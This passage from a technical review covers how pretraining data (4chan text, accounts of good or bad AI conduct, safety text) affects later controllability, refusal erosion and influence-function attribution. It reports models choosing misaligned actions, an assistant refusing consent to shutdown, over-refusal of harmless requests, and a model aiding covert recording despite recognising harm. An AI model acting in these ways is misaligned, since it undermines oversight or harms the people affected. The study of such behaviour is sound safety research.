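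| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first column of results overstates the benefit of the added documents, because the researchers wrote thousands of them for each scenario, which is close to training on the test. The second column is better evidence, because no documents matched those scenarios and the accounts of good conduct still helped far more than filtering did. Many of these accounts describe an AI that considers the bad option before rejecting it, so the model is also trained on descriptions of bad conduct, in a context that shows what is wrong with it. The rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining* have much the same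 structure.

All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on accounts of good behaviour. The model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour now did better than the unfiltered one, with or without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model has been trained on many examples of it early on. Li and colleagues gave the same explanation for their 4chan models.

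After post-training, models trained on the good accounts scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model on seven benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the model that received the accounts throughout pretraining scored 0.55, compared with 0.66 for the unfiltered model. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so nobody knows how much of these differences is due to chance. The safety test is also limited to choosing between two written options, and a model that picks the better one might not behave as well over a long task with real tools.

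### When to introduce safety text

The order of a model's training text can matter as much as its selection. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they added the rewritten text, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining* to a training run of 600 billion tokens. They began adding them at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Before the additions, each model was trained only on safe text.

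The raw model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which agrees with the earlier ablation. Starting after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest models, both before and after safety tuning. Once the models had also trained on maths problems, starting at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, however, starting at the beginning worked best in most tests, probably because the method relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text.

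Sam and colleagues also fitted probes to the models' activations to measure how cleanly they separated safe from harmful text. Starting the additions earlier made the separation cleaner, but the models with the cleanest separation weren't the safest under ordinary sampling. As with the 4chan models, recognizing harmful text better did not mean that a model controlled its output better, so a probe is a poor substitute for testing the model's behavior after correction.

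Starting earlier also increased the total amount of safety text, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing. But quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models trained on the most safety text weren't consistently the safest.

Tice and colleagues found that text added late in training can improve safety with far fewer documents. A model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of its training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, against 13.2% for one trained on them throughout, although it was given only about a tenth as many. Accounts of badly behaved AI did lasting damage when they were added late, but when they were spread across all of pretraining, the final model was better than the unfiltered one. The same documents can therefore make a model safer or less safe depending on when they are used, and a score based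 on the documents alone would not reflect this.

### Image generators

Image generators provide the clearest evidence against keeping harmful material. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different proportions of unsafe images, including nudity, violence and hate. They gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 designed to produce unsafe images.

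With no unsafe images in the training data, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe. That share rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% when 5% were, and 26.4% when 9.6% were. Harmless prompts produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, whatever the training data. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

The experiment also separated the share of bad material from its amount, which had risen together in the 4chan models. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 26.2% of outputs were unsafe when the collection held one million images and 20.6% when it held nearly eight million. The model was trained on each image more often in the smaller collection. To check whether this repetition explained the difference, the researchers trained one model for twice as long on a fixed mixture, and its rate of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%.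 For image generators, the share seems to matter more than the amount. If text works the same way, a single forum in a very large corpus would have little effect, good or bad.

Even when the researchers filtered out every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe, presumably because the model could combine harmless elements into something harmful. Fine-tuning on attractive, entirely safe images then raised the rate of unsafe outputs for every model. The rate rose most, from 16.6% to 25.3%, for the model trained without any images that the standard filter flagged as unsafe, but that model still produced fewer unsafe images than the others.

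This is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because none of these models had safety training. The experiment shows what unsafe images do to an uncorrected model, and the uncorrected 4chan models also got worse with more toxic text. Friedrich and colleagues didn't test whether training on more unsafe images would make a model respond better to correction.

In the breakdown by category, nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely followed the share of unsafe training images, but hate and self-harm didn't. A model needs specific visual knowledge to draw a naked body, whereas an image may be hateful only because of how it combines ordinary things. The number of unsafe training images in a category was also a poor predictor of how much that category added to unsafe outputs. The unmodified collection raised unsafe outputs by 4.1 points. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of its unsafe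 images but accounted for only 0.8 of those points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8.

### Does the distinction hold?

Most of these results fit the rule of removing text that supplies a dangerous skill but keeping or rewriting text that teaches a model to recognise bad conduct. Filtering removed knowledge of biology and medicine, and in image generators it worked best on categories that depend on learning what something looks like. But text models trained only on safe material were less safe than models whose training data included harmful conduct in some form.

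Removing discussion of AI from the training data cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. This goes against the earlier claim about conduct, since such text mostly teaches a disposition. The figures come from models before post-training, so they may not settle the matter. Still, they show that training on text about bad conduct can make a model more likely to copy it, and a developer who plans little post-training might reasonably prefer to filter out such text.

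Removing harmful text does not always remove a harmful skill, because a model can learn the skill from safe text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 million parameters on text about an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A sentence stating that a drug causes heart failure counted as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. A sentence naming a drug in answer to a question about how to cause heart failure counted as harmful. When only the harmful sentences were removed, the models still learned to answer the harmful questions by reversing the safe sentences. Attacks that supplied the opening of the answer succeeded 30.6% of the time, and after fine-tuning on harmless data, the models complied with 43.2% of harmful requests.

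Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. Removing a dangerous skill may therefore require deleting all the text from which a model could infer it. O'Brien and colleagues came close to doing this with a blunt list of terms, probably without losing much useful text, because weapons-related biology is a small part of the web. Filtering out hacking would be harder, since so much ordinary programming text teaches the same skills.

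Rewriting did worse than deletion in the drug world, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. The distinction between knowledge and disposition can explain the apparent conflict with what Maini and colleagues found. The rewritten sentences condemned the harm but still named the drug, which was the fact an attacker needed.

Li, Tang and colleagues also attacked SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, SafeLM complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, as did a model with ordinary pretraining. Rewritten text may keep a model from losing its safety accidentally but not protect it against deliberate attacks.

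Their own alternative keeps the text and adds a short safety verdict about every hundred words. In the drug world, combining this with deletion of the harmful sentences cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% with no loss of accuracy. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text, it held compliance after harmful fine-tuning to 7% when the developer controlled the fine-tuning process, but compliance rose to 79.5% when the attacker had full control.

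Many harmful documents teach both a skill and a disposition, and the rule has conflicting implications for them. Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve facts, and they tested whether the model complied with harmful requests, but not how much dangerous knowledge it retained. A malware tutorial rewritten as a warning might make a model more likely to refuse, but also more useful to anyone who gets past the refusal.

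## How can a gain in control be told apart from a gain in capability?

A single score for the rewritten malware tutorial would mix its effect on refusals with its effect on skill. A developer has to score the finished model separately for safety and for capability to tell the two effects apart.

### Two value functions

Let S be a set of sources, such as web pages, books and a forum. A developer pretrains a model on S, applies a fixed post-training procedure A and tests the result. Ghorbani and Zou write the score of a model trained this way as V(S, A). Safety and capability each need their own function:

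- V_safe(S, A) is the finished model's score on a safety test, where higher means safer.
- V_cap(S, A) is the same model's score on a capability test.

The simplest way to value a source is to measure how much each function changes when the developer adds it. For the 4chan models, V_safe can be defined as 100 minus the toxicity score on ToxiGen. Raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 10% then changes V_safe by −8.10 with no correction, +1.65 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), +11.41 with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and +20.05 with weak steering. The safety value of the text therefore depends on the procedure used. Ghorbani and Zou likewise argue that the value of data in general depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the data. *Who's responsible?* (2019) goes further and treats the algorithm and the data as joint contributors to a model's performance.

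A has to cover everything after pretraining, including the decoding method. When Sam and colleagues attacked their models with automatically generated jailbreaks, the timing of the safety text made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling. But with the SafeBeam search, models that received the text after 20% or 60% of training were much harder to jailbreak than the others.

A developer can calculate each source's Shapley value separately for safety and for capability, then decide later how much weight to give each. This is possible because one of the conditions that define the Shapley value is that a source's value for the sum of two scores equals the sum of its values for each.

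The two gains can't be told apart if the safety test is really another capability test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem across dozens of models. It condensed each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, using the weighted combination on which the models differed most, and checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. MT-Bench, a conversation test that the paper classed as a measure of alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with the capability score, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another.

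A developer could run the same check on V_safe by training models on different sets of sources. The problem seems unlikely for the 4chan models, because the raw models' benchmark accuracy hardly changed with the share of 4chan text, while toxicity after DPO varied by 12 points.

### Four measures of controllability

The two functions still leave open what "easier to control" means. There are at least four candidates:

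| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | V_safe after A, minus V_safe of the raw model | Favours models that start badly |
| Final safety | V_safe after A | Ignores lost capability |
| Safety at equal capability | Best V_safe that A can reach while V_cap stays above a chosen floor | Requires tests at many settings of A |
| Retained safety | V_safe after A and a later round of training | Depends on the later training |

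Improvement is the most misleading measure, even though it sounds closest to the everyday meaning of control. If A replaces every reply with the same polite sentence, all models end with zero toxicity, so each model's improvement depends only on how toxic it was before. The model that started out most abusive therefore shows the largest improvement.

The 4chan experiment is a real example of this. On RealToxicityPrompts, SFT lowered the 10% model's toxicity from 46.08 to 25.78 and the clean model's from 31.15 to 28.00. The 10% model improved by 17.15 points more, but 14.93 of those points are the extra toxicity it started with. After SFT, it was only 2.22 points less toxic than the clean model, so comparing improvements makes the 4chan text look almost eight times as useful as comparing final scores does.

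Comparing percentage reductions doesn't fix this. A model that goes from 60 unsafe replies to 24 has cut them by 60%, while one that goes from 30 to 15 has cut them by 50%, but the first still gives more unsafe replies.

Final safety avoids the problem because it ignores the starting point, but a developer can make a model safer by damaging it. Strong steering left the 10% model far less toxic than the clean one on ToxiGen (2.63 against 19.82), but with a higher loss, or prediction error (3.23 against 2.88). A model with a loss of 2.88 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens at each step, while a loss of 3.23 corresponds to about 25 tokens.

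### The 4chan models at equal capability

The fairest comparison is between models with the same loss. Li and colleagues did not match losses exactly, but some of their results come close. With weak steering, the 10% model scored 16.25 on ToxiGen at a loss of 2.65. Even with medium steering, the clean model only got down to 28.31, at a loss of 2.72. The 10% model was therefore both less toxic and better at predicting text.

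A straight line between the clean model's results at neighbouring steering strengths gives an estimate of its toxicity at other losses. The true relationship may be curved, so the estimates below are rough.

| Loss | ToxiGen, clean (estimated) | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean (estimated) | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.25 | 23.8 | 20.09 |
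| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.19 | 14.7 | 14.28 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model keeps a large advantage. On RealToxicityPrompts, the harder test, its advantage is 3.8 points at the lower loss and only 0.4 at the higher one. When both models were under medium steering, the 10% model led by 6.1 points on that test, but nearly all of that lead came from giving up more capability. The same comparison is not possible for strong steering, because Li and colleagues never steered the clean model hard enough to bring its loss near 3.23.

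The DPO results are the best evidence in the experiment that toxic text can improve control without simply trading capability for it. After DPO, the model trained with 5% 4chan text had a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.71 for the clean model, and was less toxic by 5 points on ToxiGen and almost 10 on RealToxicityPrompts. The 10% model was even less toxic, with a loss of 2.73.

But loss is a narrow measure of capability. A corrected model could predict web text well and still have lost a specific skill, and Li and colleagues ran their capability benchmarks only on the uncorrected models. Three steering strengths are also too few to show the whole trade-off. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) used a more thorough method in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained each kind of model at many settings and kept only the versions that no other version of the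 same kind beat on both losses of interest. Comparing the resulting curves shows whether one kind of pretraining is better across the whole range or only at a chosen point.

### How much refusal survives later training

A model's safety can also change after its developer has tested it, because customers fine-tune models and developers often train them further. Feng and colleagues showed that tests run before this later training can miss differences between models. They pretrained small models on web text, trained them on music text, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry text. Mixing some of the music text into pretraining hardly changed how well the models predicted music just after the music training, but after the chemistry training, the models that had seen music text in pretraining had forgotten less about music.

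In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a comparable hidden difference in refusals. They started with a version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, that had already been trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six branches of it and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text: educational web pages, web pages from a different filter, writing about values and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. They then gave all six the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers, repeating both stages with three random seeds.

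After SFT, the web and safety branches refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. They also scored within about a point of each other on capability and instruction following, so a developer running standard tests would have considered them interchangeable.

DPO then reduced refusals in both branches. The preference data rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety, so this was a side effect. Refusal erosion is the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO:

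| Harmful requests | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 points | 35.7 points | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points | 8.2 |

Erosion has the same weakness as improvement, but in reverse, because a model that never refused anything would show no erosion. The two branches started with similar refusal rates, so the distortion here is small. Subtracting the erosion leaves the web branch refusing about 57% of harmful requests and the safety branch about 64%. This 6.9-point gap is slightly smaller than the 8.2-point difference in erosion because the safety branch started a little lower.

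The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Both learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On another arithmetic task, refusal fell 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

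Pythia, a different model family, showed the same pattern under DPO. The web-text branch lost 25.3 points and the safety-text branch lost 10.5. The Pythia branches were less evenly matched beforehand, however. The safety branch started 4.7 points lower and finished 10.1 points higher, so the 14.8-point difference in losses overstates its final lead by almost half.

The other kinds of text did not protect refusals consistently, with the exception of synthetic educational text. After DPO, the branch trained on that text did not differ significantly from the safety branch in overall refusal. Its protection varied more between test sets, and there were only three seeds, but the result makes it harder to argue that the benefit depends on safety content.

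### Order and dose

Lu and colleagues also trained two models on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Under DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the model trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points in the model trained on it first. The larger drop was about the same as in models trained without safety text.

The notation V(S, A) allows only one score for a set of sources, but here the same set produced results 15 points apart. Either A must specify the training order, or the developer must shuffle the sources the same way every time.

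The importance of putting safety text last does not necessarily conflict with the benefit of early exposure that Feng and colleagues found. They mixed their music text into pretraining and then trained on more of it, whereas Lu and colleagues followed the early safety text with a long stretch of unrelated web pages. Neither experiment tested the other's schedule.

The protection was smaller in models that had already trained on more tokens. Adding 500 million tokens of safety text instead of web text reduced erosion by 9.1 points in the model trained on 49 billion tokens. This figure includes some test prompts that overlap with the safety text, and the table above excludes those prompts. In the model trained on 504 billion tokens, the reduction was 3.0 points, with too much variation between seeds to rule out zero. In the model trained on 4 trillion, it was about 0.5 points, but refusals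 on AdvBench were already close to 100%, which left little room for a difference on that benchmark.

Lu and colleagues think safety text's share of the training text matters more than its amount. At the 49-billion-token stage, 5 million tokens of safety text had almost no effect, while 50 million, about 0.1% of the earlier training text, had a clear one. If the same share is needed at larger scales, a model pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, like the largest K2-Horizon model, would need roughly 15 billion tokens of safety text. The collection in this experiment contained 219 million distinct tokens, which the researchers repeated to fill the 500 million.

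### What the safety text contained

The safety text combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft replies with critiques and revisions, much like the recontextualised text that helped refusals survive harmless fine-tuning in *Safety Pretraining*. The experiment therefore can't show whether the harmful material contributed to the result. The critiques alone might have been enough, or the harmful examples might also have been necessary.

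Separating these possibilities would take at least two more branches, one with the scenarios and unsafe drafts alone and one with the critiques alone. Lu and colleagues do rule out the simplest alternative, that the model merely saw more refusal phrases. The writing about values and AI conduct contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

The safety branch also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests after DPO. This drop is small, but the tests may not be sensitive enough to show much difference between models of this size. On one of them, the four-option exam MMLU, both branches scored about 25%, roughly what guessing would give. Nobody has yet compared retained safety at equal capability, which is probably the comparison a developer needs most.

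### Refusing harmless requests

Lu and colleagues found that the safety branch also refused harmless and borderline requests more often. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that sound dangerous but mostly aren't, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 13.5 points less in the safety branch than in the web branch, a larger difference than on any of the four sets of harmful requests in the same check. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than good judgement about when to refuse. A classifier's ratings of how harmful the answers were differed at most weakly between the branches.

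A model may be able to refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. In Pythia, both branches refused about 38% of harmless requests after DPO, but the safety branch still refused more harmful ones.

A training source that makes a model refuse more doesn't necessarily make it safer, so a safety score needs separate figures for harmful and harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

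### Errors in the scoring

A classifier's mistakes can also look like a gain in control. Toxicity classifiers often treat the names of social groups as signs of abuse. If post-training teaches a model to avoid mentioning Muslims or gay people, its toxicity score may fall even though what it writes about them, when it does mention them, is just as hostile. This matters for the 4chan models because the toxic examples in ToxiGen target particular groups. Researchers could check for this by comparing only continuations that mention the same groups and having people rate a sample of them.

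Scoring the same outputs with another classifier would also help. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes how heavily research depends on this single proprietary tool. Perspective closes at the end of December, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to a replacement, so researchers who want to compare a new scorer with Perspective need to run both on the same text before then.

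Refusals are easier to score than harmful compliance. Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten phrases appeared near its beginning. This method agreed with a trained classifier on 97% to 99% of replies, and the safety branch kept its advantage under the classifier. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. Across their tests, the rates at which harmless requests were refused correlated at 0.990 between the two judges, but the rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. For one Llama model on ToxiGen, harmful compliance was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Many of the disagreements involved partial help or answers that began with a disclaimer. If a source changes V_safe by less than the difference between judges, its measured value may depend mostly on which judge is used.

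### Recognising harm and declining to help

A model can identify a request as harmful and still help. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images as well as text. When asked about secretly recording another person, Gemini correctly identified the target and the harm to their privacy, then suggested places to hide the camera. Baichuan refused the same request, but classified it as harmless when questioned separately. Across all the models, refusal rates were 50.2% for requests they identified as harmful and 24.4% for the rest.

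*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a similar split inside language models. Steering activations along one direction made a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along another made it refuse without changing whether it classed the request as harmful. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions changed their behaviour but barely affected their internal signal of harm.

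Researchers estimating the value of objectionable text should therefore test recognition and refusal separately, both before and after later training. Text that teaches recognition could remain useful even after refusals have weakened, because a developer can read the model's internal harm signal and use it to block requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a detector built this way matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a model made for screening requests. If A includes such a detector, the same text could have a much higher safety value than if the developer relied on the model to refuse.

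## How do influence functions trace a safety behaviour back to training text?

Retraining a model without each text in turn is impractical, so influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how leaving out a text would change the result. They come from statistics, where researchers use them to measure how much one observation affects a fitted result. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled them up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

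### Deriving the formula

The starting question is how a chosen behaviour would change if one text counted slightly more in training. Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N texts. If one text, z, gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises this instead:

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the model's loss on that text. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the text, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing the text.

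At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. (A gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases.) When ε changes, θ has to shift to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the size of that shift:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of J. It describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of a behaviour f gives the influence score:

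influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The text gradient, ∇L(z, θ), gives the direction in which training on the text would push the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns that push into a movement, which is small in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other texts and larger in directions that would raise it only slightly. The behaviour gradient, ∇f(θ), converts the movement into a change in behaviour. A positive score means that giving the text more weight would increase f. Some papers define the score for removing a text, so they leave out the minus sign.

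As an example, a hypothetical model with one parameter, θ, writes 10θ toxic replies per 100. It trains on four texts, and its loss on each is (θ − x)², where x is 1, 2, 2 and 7. The average loss is lowest at θ = 3, so the trained model writes 30 toxic replies per 100. The last text's gradient is 2 × (3 − 7) = −8, the Hessian is 2 and the behaviour gradient is 10, so the text's influence is −10 × ½ × (−8) = 40.

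A second copy of that text adds a weight of ¼, so the formula predicts 10 more toxic replies. Retraining would give θ = 3.8, or 8 more. If the developer removed the text instead, the formula would predict 10 fewer toxic replies and retraining would give 13.3 fewer. The errors arise because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. With 1,000 texts and the same average, a single text would matter much less, and both predictions would be accurate to about 0.1%.

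The behaviour f has to change smoothly with the parameters, but refusal counts and toxicity scores for sampled text don't. Researchers therefore use a substitute, usually the log-probability of a particular reply to a particular prompt. For refusal, f could be the log-probability of "I can't help with that" after a harmful request. The influence scores then apply to that sentence and may not hold for other ways of refusing.

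Because the formula is linear in the weights, a forum's score is simply the sum of the scores of its posts.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up about four million terabytes.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Developers usually stop before that point, and many different sets of parameters may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant λ to its diagonal to guarantee an inverse. This addition, called damping, also changes what the score estimates. The score now estimates the effect of nudging the finished model towards a text while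 keeping its parameters and its other outputs close to where they were. Retraining from scratch could have a different effect.

Even this matrix is far too large to invert directly, so the researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works in three steps:

1. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries.
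2. It builds each block from two much smaller tables. The gradient for a weight is the product of an input to the layer and an error signal at one of its outputs. If the inputs and error signals are statistically independent, one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the error signals vary together are enough. Each has a million entries.
3. It uses the two tables to find a set of independent directions for the block, then measures the curvature along each one separately. Inverting the damped matrix then only requires dividing by each curvature plus λ.

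Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, timed influence calculations on a model with under two million parameters in the layers they analysed. After 1.2 hours of preparation, EK-FAC scored 500 texts against a query in 3.6 seconds. A more careful iterative calculation took about 15 minutes, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from EK-FAC. When the Hessian was left out and only gradients were compared, the correlation with the iterative rankings fell to 0.22. These correlations measure how closely each shortcut matches a better calculation of the same formula. They don't show that any of the scores would predict the result of retraining.

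Influence functions still require computing a gradient for every candidate text. Scoring only the texts that resemble the query reduces this computation. This makes sense for tracing a fact, but it may work badly for safety, because a search for text resembling a polite refusal is unlikely to return 4chan posts, even if they influenced the refusal.

### Why toxic text scores as harmful

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of formula. Suppose a developer takes a raw model, defines f as the log-probability of an abusive post, and calculates the influence of that same post. The loss is the negative log-probability, so the two gradients are opposites and the score becomes

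∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Influence functions can estimate how giving a training post more weight would change the model's likelihood of writing a given abusive post. With a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, an abusive post's estimated influence on its own likelihood can never be negative, and posts with similar gradients will usually get positive scores too. Toxic text therefore counts as harmful by construction when harm is measured this way.

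An influence score calculated on the raw model can't include the benefit that 4chan text brought after DPO, because the formula doesn't represent that later training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses single-stage scores to find training examples that promote toxicity and penalises them during training. If Li and colleagues are right, this method could suppress text that would have made later correction easier.

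Grosse and colleagues had a related problem when they studied an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. A fine-tuned model wrote the reply, but they calculated the influence scores on a pretrained one. They called studying the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning an important direction for future work.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that ordinary influence functions can't separate stages of training. These functions treat all the data as one pool and assume that the final parameters are optimal for all of it, although fine-tuning may have made the model forget some of its pretraining. Applied to the finished model, they come closer to estimating the effect of giving it a little more 4chan text now than the effect of having given it that text before DPO. These two effects can differ greatly.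 Tice and colleagues found that accounts of badly behaved AI did lasting damage when the model saw them late in training, but not when it saw them throughout pretraining.

### Tracing influence through two stages

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, extended the formula to cover pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Their difficulty was that if fine-tuning always reached the same best solution, its starting point wouldn't matter and no pretraining text would have any influence. Real fine-tuning usually ends close to where it started, so they modelled it as if it included a penalty for moving away. In the version that Bao and colleagues use, fine-tuning minimises

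F(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pre‖²

F is the fine-tuning loss, θ_pre is the set of pretrained parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If θ_pre shifts slightly, the fine-tuned parameters θ_fine shift by α(H_fine + αI)⁻¹ times as much, where H_fine is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix. Combining this with the earlier formula gives

influence of z on f = −α ∇f(θ_fine)ᵀ (H_fine + αI)⁻¹ H_pre⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pre)

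Read from right to left, the formula describes how the text shifts the pretrained parameters, how fine-tuning passes on part of that shift, and how the behaviour gradient measures what remains in the finished model. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature σ, a share α/(σ + α) of the shift remains. Fine-tuning therefore removes most of the shift in directions that strongly affect the fine-tuning loss and leaves much of it in the others.

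This means a text's score can change sign. Suppose a model has two parameters, where *a* is its tendency to write abuse and *b* is its ability to recognise abuse, and its toxicity is 2a − b. Each unit of extra weight on a forum post raises *a* by 4 and *b* by 3. Fine-tuning has a curvature of 9 along *a* and 1 along *b*, and α is 1, so a tenth of the change in *a* and half of the change in *b* remain.

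| Model | Change in *a* | Change in *b* | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | +4 | +3 | +5 |
| Fine-tuned | +0.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 |

The post makes the raw model more toxic and the finished model less toxic. Li and colleagues explain their 4chan results in roughly this way, though nobody has measured the quantities involved in a real model.

The formula assumes that both training stages reached a minimum, and it replaces the actual course of fine-tuning with an imaginary penalty. Bao and colleagues checked whether fine-tuned models stay close to their pretrained versions. In two pairs of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the distance between the two sets of weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. But a small change in weights can still produce a large change in behaviour, and heavier post-training may move a model further.

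The formula also requires a fixed fine-tuning loss. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both have one, but reinforcement learning does not, because it produces new training examples as the model changes. The formula would need another term to cover steering, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

Bao and colleagues also leave the constant α out of their scores. This doesn't affect which texts rank as most influential, but the scores no longer estimate the size of the effect, which would matter to anyone who wanted to base payments on them.

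### Tests on images and facts

Chen and colleagues tested their scores against retraining, using small image classifiers. They pretrained one model to tell birds from frogs, fine-tuned it on eight other categories, and repeated both stages with individual pretraining images removed. When fine-tuning left the pretrained layers fixed, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.62. It was 0.47 in a similar test with handwritten digits. When fine-tuning updated all the layers, as full fine-tuning of a language model does, the correlation dropped to 0.40, so the scores explained about 16% of the variation.

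Removing the 10% of pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. Tripling the fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the average size of the scores from 0.22 to 0.15, so a source's measured influence may depend on how much post-training follows.

Bao and colleagues tested the method on language models by tracing facts. They asked BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, questions such as where a person was born. A good method should give its highest scores to the sentences that state the answer. When the damping was small, multi-stage scores did better at this than single-stage scores and simple word matching, though even the best results were far from perfect. The gap between the two kinds of influence score nearly disappeared at the largest damping value.

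In another example, a model wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score was relevant but contradicted the answer. It said that fortune cookies were not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from Kyoto.

Fact tracing is also easier to check than safety tracing would be, because a reader can see whether a text states where a person was born, but no one knows in advance which pretraining texts make DPO work better. A safety test would have to compare the influence scores with the results of retraining, as Chen and colleagues did with images.

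No one appears to have published such a test, or to have applied multi-stage influence to refusal or detoxification. The nearest studies cover only one stage. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) trace refusals to fine-tuning examples, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces a loss of safety to fine-tuning documents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for the origins of bad behaviour in pretraining-style text, but it uses correlations within a substitute corpus because the models' own training data is not public. Retraining with the documents added or removed would have been a direct test, but it was too expensive.

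### Differentiating through the training run

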